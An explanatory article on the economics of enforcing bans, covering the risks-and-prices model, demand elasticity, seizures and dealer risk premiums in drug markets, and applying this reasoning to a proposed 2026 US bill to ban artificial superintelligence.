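# The economics of enforcing bans on lucrative goods: risks, prices and a possible ban on autonomous AI agents

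## What a ban does to a market

The economics of enforcing bans is the study of how banning a good affects its price and the people who buy and sell it. A ban here means a law against making, selling or using something at all, rather than a tax or a licensing requirement. Most of the research is about illegal drugs, and most of it starts from the "risks and prices" model, in which enforcement makes supplying the good risky, suppliers charge more to compensate for the risk, and the higher price leads some buyers to stop buying. The higher price also rewards the suppliers who stay in the market.

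Cocaine shows how large the effect can be. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, report that a kilogram sold for less than $1,500 on leaving Colombia and around $15,000 on reaching Miami. FedEx would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. These are historical figures, but the proportions matter more than the dollar amounts. The trip added about $13,500 to the price of the cocaine, roughly 270 times the courier's fee. Cocaine is no harder to carry than sugar, so the difference comes from its illegality and the pay people demand for risking prison.

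### Supply, demand and elasticity

Economists describe a market with two curves. The demand curve shows how much buyers want at each price, and it slopes downwards because people buy less of a thing when it costs more. The supply curve shows how much sellers will provide at each price. The market settles where the curves cross, at the price where sellers offer as much as buyers want.

Enforcement against sellers shifts the supply curve up. If police lock up more dealers, the remaining dealers want a higher price for any given amount. The supply curve then crosses the demand curve at a higher price and a smaller quantity. How much the quantity falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. The number is negative, but writers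 usually drop the sign. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity, ignoring the sign, is less than one.

Suppose buyers take 1,000 units a week at $100 each, spending $100,000, and enforcement raises the price by 10 percent to $110. With an elasticity of 0.5, purchases fall by 5 percent to 950 units, and total spending rises to $104,500. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases fall by 15 percent to 850 units, and spending drops to $93,500. For small changes, a one percent price rise changes the sellers' revenue by about (1 − e) percent, where e is the size of the elasticity.

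So a ban on a good with inelastic demand can reduce the quantity sold while increasing the total spent on it. This matters for drugs because some harms depend on the quantity sold and others on the money spent. Caulkins and Reuter put overdose, dependence and crimes committed while intoxicated in the first group, and corruption, theft by users who need cash and violence between dealers in the second. Tougher enforcement against an inelastic market would reduce the first group of harms and increase the second, which is why they call elasticity perhaps the most important single parameter in judging supply control. Almost all serious studies find that drug users buy less when prices rise, but they disagree a good deal about how much less.

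### Why a large markup need not mean a large profit

Caulkins and Reuter argue that smuggling is a competitive business, so a markup of $13,500 on a kilogram is not monopoly profit. In a competitive trade, nobody can keep newcomers out. If smugglers earned far more than was needed to make the work worthwhile, others would join and undercut them, and the price would fall until the pay just covered the costs. Researchers disagreed in the 1980s about whether drug markets are generally competitive, but by 2010 the common view was that they are.

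Sellers' costs include compensation for risk. Miners and deep-sea divers earn more than building workers who do comparable jobs in safer places, because their work is more dangerous. Smugglers and dealers likewise need a risk premium, which is extra money for accepting the chance of arrest, loss of goods or violence. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968; reprint of 1974) makes a similar point about theft in a footnote. If thieving is competitive, the takings roughly equal the combined value of the thieves' time (including time they can expect to spend in prison), their capital and their compensation for risk.

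The premium is an average, and individual smugglers' outcomes vary widely. A smuggler who is never caught may well get rich, while another who goes to prison on the second trip would have done better in a legal job. People who look only at the successful smugglers overestimate how profitable smuggling is, much as they would overestimate the returns from a lottery if they interviewed only the winners.

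Illegality also makes the work inefficient. Simple machines could dilute and package drugs for a small fraction of the cost of doing it by hand, but dealers still work by hand because police can easily find and seize a fixed workshop full of equipment. Dealers also keep small stocks at the point of sale and have to watch for police and robbers. The extra costs raise the price of drugs without adding to dealers' profits.

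A ban's effect on prices also depends on whether supply is competitive. Competitive suppliers have no spare profit, so when enforcement raises their costs they must raise their prices or leave the trade. A monopolist might accept a lower profit instead of passing on the full increase.

### The ban, extra enforcement and seizures

People who argue about prohibition tend to mix up the effects of the ban itself, of more enforcement of an existing ban, and of seizures. These effects differ, at least for drugs.

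Caulkins and Reuter conclude that illegality plus a modest level of enforcement, roughly that of the United States in 1980, can keep a drug far more expensive and far harder to find than it would be in a legal market. The disadvantages of illegal trade help explain why. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter’s Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, notes that illegal traders have no courts to settle their disputes and cannot openly advertise or build a brand. They must also hide from a small police force almost as carefully as from a large one. Caulkins and Reuter even think that halving the budget for stopping drugs on the way into the country might change little, since the remaining enforcement might be enough to keep traffickers taking costly precautions.

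Adding enforcement to an existing ban may not raise the price further. A seller's risk depends on enforcement intensity, meaning enforcement effort per unit of the banned good traded, so total arrests can mislead. In the early 1980s the American cocaine market may have grown even faster than the number of people in prison for selling cocaine, so a seller could have faced less risk in 1985 than in 1981 even though more sellers were in prison. But Caulkins and Reuter find it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of incarceration was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, while the purity-adjusted price was only a quarter as high. This is the price per gram of pure drug, so a gram of powder that is half cocaine and costs $100 counts as $200. Under the simple model, such an increase in risk should have raised the price.

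Pollack and Reuter (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They accept that prohibition raises prices far above legal levels, but find little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The few studies available used many different measures and all had serious problems, so they give some reason to doubt that the extra effect is large, but only weak support for saying that it is zero. Established mass markets may also be a special case. Caulkins and Reuter believe that enforcement does more to stop such markets forming than to shrink them afterwards.

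Two common arguments therefore fail because they confuse the effect of a ban with the effect of enforcing it harder. The first is that the ban on drugs is useless because decades of tougher enforcement did not raise prices. The second is that doubling the police effort would double the markup on cocaine, because that markup is already huge. Aziani counts the distinction between choosing a legal regime and making choices within it among the lasting lessons of Peter Reuter's work.

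When customs officers seize cocaine, suppliers in the long run ship more to replace it, so consumption does not fall by the amount seized. If a third of every shipment is seized, suppliers send 1.5 kilograms to deliver one and lose the other half-kilogram. Seizures therefore work like a tax equal to the cost of replacing what was lost. Aziani calls enforcement a "stochastic tax", meaning one that falls on suppliers at random. The tax is low near the source, where the export price is $1,500 per kilogram. Replacing the lost half-kilogram there costs $750, or 5 percent of the landed price in Miami. The same half-kilogram lost near the street, where a gram sold for over $100, would be worth more than $50,000.

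The tonnage seized in a year is therefore a poor measure of success, because it rises both when officers get better at finding drugs and when traffickers send more. An unexpected seizure can still cause a shortage until suppliers adjust. Seizures also often come with arrests, which harm suppliers much more than the loss of the goods does.

### From crime to drugs to AI

The approach goes back to Becker, who proposed in 1968 to analyse crime with the ordinary economics of choice. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere, and that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits more than in their basic motives. Since police, courts and prisons cost money, he could then ask how much enforcement is worth buying and how many offences a society should permit. In *Risks and Prices* (1986),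 Reuter and Kleiman applied this kind of reasoning to drug markets. They argued that a five-year federal campaign against marijuana and cocaine had not made either noticeably scarcer because it targeted importers and high-level distributors. These account for only a modest share of the retail price, so even a big increase in their risks would barely change what users paid. Twenty-five years later, Caulkins and Reuter still accepted the central insight but thought it incomplete, because it describes where a market ends up on average in the long run and not how it may behave before then.

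The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence because legislators have proposed banning some forms of it. The most prominent American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Sanders's office announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors unveiled it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying such a system. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

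The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a second prohibition, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the ban would cover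 systems that leading companies have already built.

A ban on something nobody wants needs hardly any enforcement. The comparison with drugs is worth attempting because a ban on AI that can do valuable work would also leave willing buyers. A firm or group that ran such a system in secret would have to weigh the expected earnings against the chance of a long prison sentence. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. Lawful substitutes would make demand for the banned systems more elastic, but only for tasks that the substitutes do nearly as well.

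The bill is not law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. On December 2, 2026, Gioino, in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), reported that it had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. However, Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

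### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has yet enforced a ban on autonomous AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. The evidence therefore comes from other markets, and each kind of evidence is relevant to a different question.

- Price accounts divide the street price of a banned good into wages, replacement of seized stock, compensation for risk and so on. They show how much of the price illegality explains at one moment. They cannot tell anyone what another thousand police officers would do.
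- Bans imposed and lifted, such as American alcohol Prohibition or the recent legalisation of cannabis, bear most directly on the effect of the ban itself. Tastes, incomes and taxes change over the same years, which makes the effect hard to isolate.
- Statistical studies compare places or periods with more and less enforcement, and so address what extra enforcement adds. Their great difficulty is that police react to the market. A boom in drug selling can bring more arrests and lower prices together, and a careless reader would conclude that arrests make drugs cheap.
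- Sudden supply disruptions, when a drug becomes scarce or expensive within weeks or months, reveal how buyers respond to price and how fast suppliers recover. What they reveal about the long run is less certain.
- Prices of smuggled AI chips come closest to the case of AI. United States export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the markup that smugglers charge gives some idea of the risk premium on AI hardware. But a chip is an input, and the controls leave most uses of AI legal.

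## Theory: how suppliers' risks become prices

In Reuter and Kleiman's 1986 model, prison sentences raise the price that drug users pay, even though dealers lose years of their lives rather than money, because the sentences affect whether dealers stay in the trade. *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (Caulkins and MacCoun, 2003) reduces the argument to a few propositions. People sell drugs mainly to make money. The trade is competitive, because it takes little skill or capital and no established seller is big enough to gain by keeping newcomers out. Ordinary business costs are too small to explain the price of drugs.

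These propositions fit into one equation. A dealer's economic return equals

revenue − cost of the drugs − ordinary business costs − money value of the risks.

The money value of a risk is the smallest payment for which a dealer would accept it. Competition keeps dealers' earnings, after subtracting the value of their risks, at roughly what they could earn elsewhere. So if police make prison more likely, dealers' markups must rise to cover the added risk. Otherwise some dealers leave, the drug becomes scarcer and its price rises until the markup compensates those who remain. The retail price is the cost of the crop plus the markups at every stage from the farm to the street.

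### What a dealer's risks are worth

Caulkins and MacCoun illustrate the equation with figures that Reuter, MacCoun and Patrick Murphy gathered on street dealers in Washington, DC, in the 1980s. Someone who sold regularly for a year made about $27,000 after paying for the drugs. The researchers estimated the chances of injury, death and prison in that year, and assumed how much compensation a dealer might want for each.

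| Risk | Chance in a year | Assumed value | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 7% | $30,000 | $2,100 |
| Death | 1.4% | $7,500 per percentage point | $10,500 |
| Prison, 18 months on average | 22% | $27,000 per year served | $8,910 |
| All three | | | $21,510 |

That leaves about $5,500. Regular dealers sold for roughly 16 hours a week, so they earned $6.65 an hour after subtracting compensation for the risks. Those who also had legal jobs typically earned $7 an hour in them. The model requires the two wages to be close, but the match depends heavily on the dollar values assumed for the risks. If dealers had wanted $10,000 for each percentage point of the risk of death, the same calculation would give less than $2.50 an hour.

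On these figures, about four-fifths of a dealer's income is risk premium, and well over half of that premium compensates for the risk of violence, mostly from other criminals. Reuter and Kleiman saw this as a limit on how far police can raise prices, since police control only part of the danger. Doubling the chance of prison would raise the income the Washington dealer required by $8,910, or a third.

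When dealers work for an organisation, they receive the risk premium as wages. The National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010) therefore measures the effect of extra street arrests on unit cost by the increase in what the organisation must pay its sellers.

### The cost of replacing seized drugs

Seizures are easier to price because the lost goods have a market value. If officers seize a share *s* of all shipments, then for each kilogram delivered, suppliers must send 1/(1 − *s*) kilograms and lose *s*/(1 − *s*). This loss, written θ, equals the odds of a shipment being seized. If buying a kilogram and bringing it to the point of seizure costs *c*, seizures add θ*c* to the cost of each kilogram delivered.

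The odds of seizure rise faster than the share seized. They are one to nine when officers seize a tenth, one to two when they seize a third and one to one when they seize half. The replacement cost, *c*, also varies widely. Reuter (1988), in *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction*, put the cost of replacing a kilogram of cocaine at about $5,000 in Bolivia and almost $45,000 once it was on sale in Chicago.

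| Share seized | Sent per kilogram delivered | Extra cost if lost in Bolivia | Extra cost if lost in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 kg | $560 | $5,000 |
| One third | 1.5 kg | $2,500 | $22,500 |
| 50% | 2 kg | $5,000 | $45,000 |

A pure kilogram sold in gram units brought in about $250,000 at the time. Seizing a third of everything that left Bolivia would therefore have added about 1 percent to the retail price, before any further mark-ups. Reuter calls judging enforcement by the weight of drugs seized the "quantity illusion".

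Smugglers can also spend money to avoid seizures, by hiring better pilots or hiding smaller loads, or they can travel cheaply and lose more. When the American Coast Guard stepped up its patrols against marijuana in the late 1970s, smugglers split their cargoes, and the average seizure fell from ten tons in 1978 to five in 1986. The choice depends partly on what the drug costs to replace. Reuter suggests that as cocaine became cheaper in Colombia, smugglers may have spent less on protecting it, in which case officers would have seized a larger share without getting any better at their work. Conversely, when patrols improve, smugglers can spend so much more on avoidance that officers seize very little, though the patrols would still raise the price.

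### Whose risk adds most to each gram

Suppose a smuggler moves 500 kilograms a year and wants $5 million for the risk. Spread over 500,000 grams, that adds $10 to the price of each gram. A street dealer who sells half a kilogram a year and wants $50,000 for the risk adds $100 per gram, ten times as much as the smuggler, even though the dealer wants only a hundredth of the money.

The numbers are invented, but Caulkins and Reuter use the same reasoning to explain why most of the money in the drug trade goes to people at the bottom, even though those higher up have the largest individual incomes. Actual smuggling fees fit the pattern. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Defense, gives the example of a pilot who receives $250,000 for flying in 250 kilograms of cocaine, or $1 a gram. If tighter air patrols doubled the fee,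 users would pay roughly $1 more for a pure gram that already cost about $250.

Reuter proposes judging how much a dealer's arrest would hurt the trade by the value he adds, meaning the difference between what he pays and what he charges, because the quantity he handles is a poor guide. In one example, a dealer buys ten kilograms a month at $30,000 each and resells them in two lots at $32,000 a kilogram, adding $20,000. Another dealer buys a single kilogram for $40,000 and sells it by the ounce for about $70,000, adding about $30,000. The one-kilogram dealer takes on more of the risk of distribution, and the trade would have to pay more to replace him.

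To raise the price by the full $100, police would have to threaten all 1,000 of the street dealers needed to sell the 500 kilograms that one smuggler brings in, so it doesn't follow that they should concentrate on the street. Reuter and Kleiman thought street enforcement against cocaine and marijuana was unlikely to raise prices that much, because the two markets were enormous and few of the final sales took place in public.

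### From the border to the street

Cocaine may change hands half a dozen times between the importer and the user. Pass-through is how much a price rise at one of these stages raises the price at later ones. It largely determines what interdiction, which means seizing drugs and arresting couriers on their way into a country, can achieve.

Caulkins and Reuter consider heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram when imported at El Paso and sells in Chicago, in 200-milligram units, for the equivalent of $500,000 a kilogram. In their example, better interdiction raises the import price to $75,000. Under additive pass-through, the import price is the cost of a raw material. Each dealer pays $25,000 more and charges $25,000 more, so the retail price rises to about $525,000, or slightly more in practice because dealers have to replace heroin lost along the way at the new price. Under multiplicative pass-through,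 dealers' other costs grow in proportion to the value of the drug. More valuable heroin is a greater temptation to employees, customers and robbers, so every dealer needs more protection and more compensation. The retail price therefore rises by the same 50 percent as the import price, to $750,000.

With a constant elasticity of demand of 0.5, drug purchases would fall by about 2 percent under the additive assumption and about 18 percent under the multiplicative one.

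#### The *Sealing the Borders* simulation

Reuter and colleagues studied whether the armed forces could reduce cocaine and marijuana use by helping to police the borders. They assumed pass-through was nearer the additive end. They supposed that dealers wanted a return of 100 percent a year on money tied up in stock and that the drug took three months to get from the border to the user, so each extra dollar on the import price would add $1.25 to the retail price. They then raised this to two dollars to allow for a greater risk of theft. Under this rule, the retail price in the heroin example would be $550,000.

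The researchers also thought earlier studies had been too optimistic because they assumed that smugglers would carry on as before. In their simulation, smugglers had eleven routes and moved shipments between them as they learned which routes were dangerous. At the start, they lost 20 percent of shipments on ten of the routes. On the eleventh, couriers carried cocaine over the Mexican border on their bodies, which cost a lot in wages but lost only 10 percent. The researchers then raised the seizure rate to 50 percent on more and more of the other ten routes.

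| Routes with a 50% seizure rate | Cost of smuggling cocaine | Cost of getting it to users | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | +38% | about +4% | −15% |
| Ten | +70% | under +10% | −25% |

The cost increases come from runs in which smugglers delivered a fixed quantity, and the falls in consumption come from later runs that let buyers and exporters respond. The consumption figures are less certain because nobody had yet estimated from data how strongly cocaine users responded to price, so the researchers had to assume it. Drops of this size imply a strong response. Reuter also doubted that any government could raise the seizure rate to 50 percent on every air and sea route at once.

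In the run with ten dangerous routes, American cocaine consumption fell from 127.5 tons to 97.5, while seizures rose from about 32 tons to 78. Total shipments therefore rose from about 160 tons to 176, so growers would have sold more even though Americans used less. Reuter and colleagues believed that interdiction had probably raised the export earnings of Bolivia, Colombia and Peru in this way. Aziani points out that the result depends on how buyers and growers respond to price, but finds that later research has increasingly confirmed it for cocaine.

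Marijuana smugglers were more vulnerable in the simulation. Replacing the drug makes up a smaller part of their costs, and consumption fell by 60 percent when ten routes were dangerous. However, the simulation left out American growers, who would have supplied some of the missing marijuana.

Reuter and colleagues concluded that more interdiction was unlikely to do much about cocaine, mainly because smuggling accounted for only about 10 percent of its final price. That argument holds only if pass-through is roughly additive, meaning that a one-dollar rise in the import price adds about a dollar to the retail price. If dealers down the chain instead raise their prices in proportion, a rise in the import price raises the retail price by the same percentage, even though smuggling accounts for only a tenth of it.

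#### Why the data did not settle the question

Reuter admitted in 1988 that recent data fit his view poorly, because retail cocaine prices had fallen almost in proportion to import prices, which is the multiplicative pattern. He still thought it very unlikely that dealers in a competitive market would keep to a fixed percentage mark-up, because a rival who charged only for his actual costs and risks could undercut them. Several research teams later found that kilogram and retail prices for cocaine also moved in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s.

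Caulkins and Reuter give a good reason not to treat this as proof. Apart from occasional shortages, cocaine prices fell throughout the period, so a common cause could have lowered them at every stage. The industry was growing, and the spread of crack may have let wholesalers and retailers operate on a larger scale at lower cost. Import and retail prices would then have fallen together even if neither affected the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would need changes in the import price that were unrelated to conditions in the retail market.

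Some evidence also counts against the multiplicative view, at least for the earliest stages. The prices of coca leaf in Peru and opium in Afghanistan have swung widely with little or no visible effect on the price of crack in Los Angeles or heroin in London. If pass-through were proportional from the farm onward, every user would have noticed those swings. Jonathan Caulkins and the drug-policy researcher David Boyum separately suggested as a compromise that pass-through is additive among wholesalers and becomes multiplicative near the street, where a small packet is worth a great deal. The heroin prices in Thomas Pietschmann's 2004 study of the Eastern Hemisphere fit that mixture. Caulkins and Reuter still called the question open in 2010, though Aziani described the price structure as roughly additive in 2026.

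### Why those who escape get richer

Competition determines what the marginal dealer, the one who is only just willing to take part, can expect on average, but individual dealers' outcomes differ. Caulkins and Reuter imagine a group of dealers who each face a 50 percent chance of a prison term that they would accept only for $500,000. Each therefore demands an extra $250,000. Half of them avoid prison and come out $250,000 ahead. The others also receive the $250,000, but they serve a sentence that they count as a $500,000 loss, so they end up $250,000 worse off than if they had never taken the risk.

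If the sentence doubles and dealers would want $1 million to serve it, the premium rises to $500,000. Dealers who stay free are then $500,000 better off and those who go to prison are $500,000 worse off, so the average gain is still zero. In general, if *p* is the chance of prison and *L* is the payment that would make up for the sentence, the premium is *pL*. Dealers who escape prison gain *pL* and those who don't lose (1 − *p*)*L*. Weighted by their probabilities, these amounts cancel for any *L*, but the difference between the two outcomes is always *L*.

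After the change, the trade would be more attractive to someone who underrated the risk, but not to someone who judged it correctly. Suppose a person believes the chance of prison is 40 percent when it is really 50. Under the original sentence he expects to gain $250,000 − 0.4 × $500,000, or $50,000. Under the doubled sentence he expects $100,000. His mistake is the same size as before, but dealing now looks twice as profitable to him. If enough people like him enter, they will bid the premium down towards the amount they think compensates for the risk, and the price will rise by less than the model predicts.

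Such mistakes are easy to make because people in the neighbourhood see the dealers who have money but not those in prison. Caulkins and Reuter worry that young people with poor prospects in legal work will take the successful dealers as role models. They cite Steven Levitt and Sudhir Venkatesh's study of a Chicago gang's accounts, which found many losers and a few big winners. Aziani makes the related point that tougher enforcement can raise dealers' cash income without raising their profit after accounting for risk. An outsider who saw only the cash would conclude that tougher enforcement had made dealing more rewarding.

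### Do dealers judge the risks correctly?

Even if some dealers calculate poorly, the model holds as long as some people on the margin of the trade respond to changes in risk and reward, as Reuter notes. Caulkins and MacCoun doubt that even this condition is reliably met.

Caulkins and MacCoun's main argument is that new dealers consider one sales cycle at a time, whereas economists usually calculate risks by the year. A newcomer decides whether to buy one batch, divide it and sell it, which takes between a few hours and a week. Caulkins and MacCoun assume 60 such cycles in a year. A single cycle offers a profit of $450 and a better than 99 percent chance that nothing bad will happen, while a full year offers $27,000 and only a 64 percent chance of avoiding arrest, prison and death. Many people who would refuse to deal for a year on those terms might agree to one cycle, and then to another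 the following week.

Caulkins and MacCoun support this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. It holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they are trying to escape a loss. Using several simple formulas with this property, Caulkins and MacCoun find that a person would at first sell for one cycle but refuse to commit to a year, and that after some success he would carry on for the year as well. By then he is used to the income, so giving it up feels like a certain loss, and he will gamble to avoid it.

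Other parts of prospect theory weaken the case, as Caulkins and MacCoun acknowledge. People feel losses more keenly than gains. With typical values for that effect, nobody in their example would deal on either view, although a profit of $650 a cycle would restore the difference between the two. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and when the calculation includes this, nobody deals in any of their examples. Many people do deal, so the full theory plainly leaves out something about them. Caulkins and MacCoun say they cannot measure how far dealers depart from rational choice and aim only to show that large departures are plausible.

 

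Their points about information avoid that difficulty. On these figures, nine out of ten new dealers would sell for three months without incident, and people who break a law and get away with it tend to lower their estimate of the risk. Arrests also come in clusters, because police use one dealer to find his associates. Most dealers who are still free therefore know fewer arrested dealers than the overall arrest rate would suggest. Many dealers also use drugs themselves, which can impair their judgement.

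Misjudgement of this kind would weaken the link between risk and price but need not eliminate it. A dealer who always underestimates the danger by half will ask for too small a premium, but he will still ask for more when the danger doubles. Enforcement would have no effect on the price only if dealers did not notice that the danger had changed.

Boyum's objection explains why they might take a long time to notice. A legal firm that sells below cost runs out of money and closes, so the firms that survive are mostly those that cover their costs. But a drug dealer is never billed for the risks he takes, which make up a large part of his costs. If competition pushed the Washington dealer's income down from $27,000 to $20,000, he would not be fully compensated for his risks, valued at $21,510, and would earn nothing for his time. He would still have $20,000 in cash and no creditors. Inefficient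 or reckless dealers can carry on like this until they are arrested or hurt, and meanwhile they hold down the price for everyone else. Caulkins and Reuter infer that a longer sentence for selling a kilogram of cocaine might take a long time to affect the price, because people in the trade would first have to learn of the change and act on it.

### Dealers with an advantage

The simple model also assumes that all dealers face the same risks. In *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor (2006) consider a market in which some places are safer to sell from, perhaps because they have clear sight-lines and several ways out. Nobody can legally buy or rent these places, so the most violent dealers take them.

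In their numerical example, there are five sheltered sites and plenty of ordinary ones. A dealer who sells *q* units has costs of 1 + *q*² at a sheltered site and 9 + *q*² at an ordinary one. The fixed part of the cost, 1 or 9, represents the risk of arrest. Buyers want 120 − 10*p* units at price *p*. Dealers open ordinary sites until the price falls to 6, where those sites make no profit. Police then put more pressure on the ordinary sites, which raises the fixed cost there from 9 to 16.

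| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 6 | 8 |
| Units sold | 60 | 40 |
| Number of dealers | 20 | 10 |
| Total revenue | 360 | 320 |
| Profit at an ordinary site | 0 | 0 |
| Profit at a sheltered site | 8 | 15 |

Here, enforcement raises the price and cuts sales by a third, as its supporters want, and even total revenue falls. But the five most violent dealers nearly double their profits, because the price has risen to cover risks that they don't face. Longer sentences for everyone have almost the same effect. Because the sheltered dealers are seldom caught, their profit rises to about 14. Caulkins and colleagues fear that dealers would fight harder for the sheltered sites once those sites were worth more.

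Arresting violent dealers can lower drug prices. When the most feared dealer goes to prison, the next one takes over his site, everyone below moves up a place, and a new dealer enters at the bottom. If the hierarchy rested on threats alone, supply and price don't change. If the dealers had actually been fighting, the market is now safer. Dealers then need less compensation for the danger, so the price falls and users buy more.

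Caulkins and colleagues don't claim that this explains the actual fall in drug prices. Caulkins and Reuter think a decline in violence may have contributed, since American cocaine users have grown older and their dealers have probably become less violent. The share of people entering treatment for cocaine who were under 30 fell from 40 percent in 1992 to 26 percent in 2006. But there is very little direct evidence of what dealers now charge for the risk of being shot.

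## Theory: when enforcement is worth its cost

The costs that enforcement imposes on suppliers are also a loss to society. According to Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, whether the fall in consumption is worth that loss depends mainly on the price elasticity of demand. They find that when demand is inelastic, a ban is worthwhile only if consumption does a great deal of harm, and that a tax would usually work better.

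### The price of a banned good

Becker and colleagues assume a competitive trade in which every supplier has the same cost per unit, however much he sells. The price then depends on four quantities:

- *c* is the production cost, meaning what a unit would cost in a legal, untaxed market.
- *A* is avoidance spending per unit. It includes all the extra costs of working in secret.
- *F* is the penalty for being caught, converted into money, per unit.
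- *θ* is the odds of being caught, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability.

A supplier who sends out one unit spends *c* + *A*. With probability *p* the police catch him, confiscate the unit and impose the penalty. Otherwise he sells it at the price *P*. He breaks even when

(1 − *p*)*P* = *c* + *A* + *pF*.

Dividing by 1 − *p*, and noting that 1/(1 − *p*) equals 1 + *θ*, gives

*P* = (*c* + *A*)(1 + *θ*) + *θF*.

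Competition keeps the price equal to the sum of the legal cost *c*, the avoidance spending *A*, the cost of replacing confiscated goods *θ*(*c* + *A*), and compensation for punishment *θF*.

Suppliers choose how much to spend on avoidance. An extra dollar per unit adds 1 + *θ* dollars to the cost of each unit sold, because the supplier also spends it on the units that police seize. The supplier gains from spending it if it reduces the expected loss from being caught by more than 1 + *θ* dollars per unit sold. Heavier penalties increase that loss, so suppliers spend more on avoidance.

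For example, suppose production costs $10, the penalty is worth $90, and the odds of being caught equal *E*/*A*, where *E* is enforcement intensity and *A* is the seller's level of avoidance. The level of avoidance that minimizes the seller's total cost is then 10 times the square root of *E*. The table shows what happens when the government raises *E* from 1 to 4.

| | Before | After, if avoidance stayed the same | After, with more avoidance |
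|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being caught | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Production cost | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Avoidance spending | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Replacing confiscated goods | $2 | $8 | $6 |
| Compensation for punishment | $9 | $36 | $18 |
| Price | $31 | $64 | $54 |

Quadrupling enforcement only doubles suppliers' odds of being caught, because they hide better. The price still rises by 74 percent, or $23, of which $10 comes from the extra hiding.

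### Why elasticity matters so much

Revenue in a competitive trade just covers costs, so buyers' total spending equals the value of everything the trade uses up, including labour, lost goods and years in prison. Enforcement that raises this spending therefore also raises the value of the resources used.

With a constant elasticity of size *e*, the quantity sold is proportional to *P*^(−*e*) and total spending to *P*^(1−*e*). Doubling the price then has these effects:

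| Elasticity | Change in quantity | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −29% | +41% |
| −1 | −50% | none |
| −1.5 | −65% | −29% |

Enforcement reduces consumption of the good whether the price elasticity of demand is −0.5 or −1.5. But at −0.5 it increases the amount of labor and money that goes into supplying the good, while at −1.5 it reduces that amount.

The same would hold for a monopoly facing demand with constant elasticity, since a monopolist would raise the price in proportion to costs. But a monopolist would never settle on a price where demand was inelastic, because he could earn more by raising it. Becker and colleagues therefore take the low elasticities measured for drugs as evidence against a pure monopoly.

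Prieger and Kulick (2015), in *Violence in Illicit Markets*, show that when enforcement also threatens buyers, sellers' revenue can fall even if demand is inelastic, because fewer people buy at any given price. The results of Becker and colleagues therefore apply most directly where police pursue only sellers. Cornerstone Research, under contract to the tobacco company Altria, funded Prieger and Kulick's study.

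### How much harm justifies a ban

Suppose at first that enforcement costs the government nothing. Society gains the value of consumption, *V*(*Q*), and gives up the resources that the trade uses, *PQ*. The best quantity is the one at which the last unit adds as much to social value as it adds to those resources. The second amount is marginal revenue, the change in total revenue from selling one more unit:

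marginal revenue = *P* + *Q*(*dP*/*dQ*) = *P*(1 + 1/ε).

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, which is negative. When demand is inelastic, marginal revenue is negative, so reducing sales by one unit increases the resources used. If that unit had any positive social value, enforcement would lose that value and use more resources. The government would then do better not to enforce the ban, even if consumption did some harm to other people.

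At an elasticity of −0.5, marginal revenue is −*P*. The marginal social value of the good is the price users would pay, *P*, minus the harm a unit does to others, *H*. Enforcement is worthwhile only if this value is below marginal revenue, so *H* must be more than twice *P*. In general, *H* must exceed *P*/*e*, where *e* is the absolute value of the elasticity.

The earlier example of a market with 1,000 weekly sales at $100 shows where the factor of two comes from. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 percent price rise cut sales by 50 units and raised spending by $4,500. Users also lost 50 units that they valued at about $105 each, or $5,250. The total loss was $9,750, or $195 per unit prevented, about twice the price. At an elasticity of −1.5, the harm would have to exceed only two-thirds of the price.

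Harm above the threshold justifies enforcement, but only up to a point. If each unit did $300 of harm and the elasticity were −0.5, the best price would be $150. Above that price, preventing the sale of another unit would cost more than the harm avoided. With other demand curves, moderate enforcement can be the worst choice. If the first reductions in sales cost more than the harm they prevent, but the last ones cost less, the government should either leave the market alone or suppress it completely.

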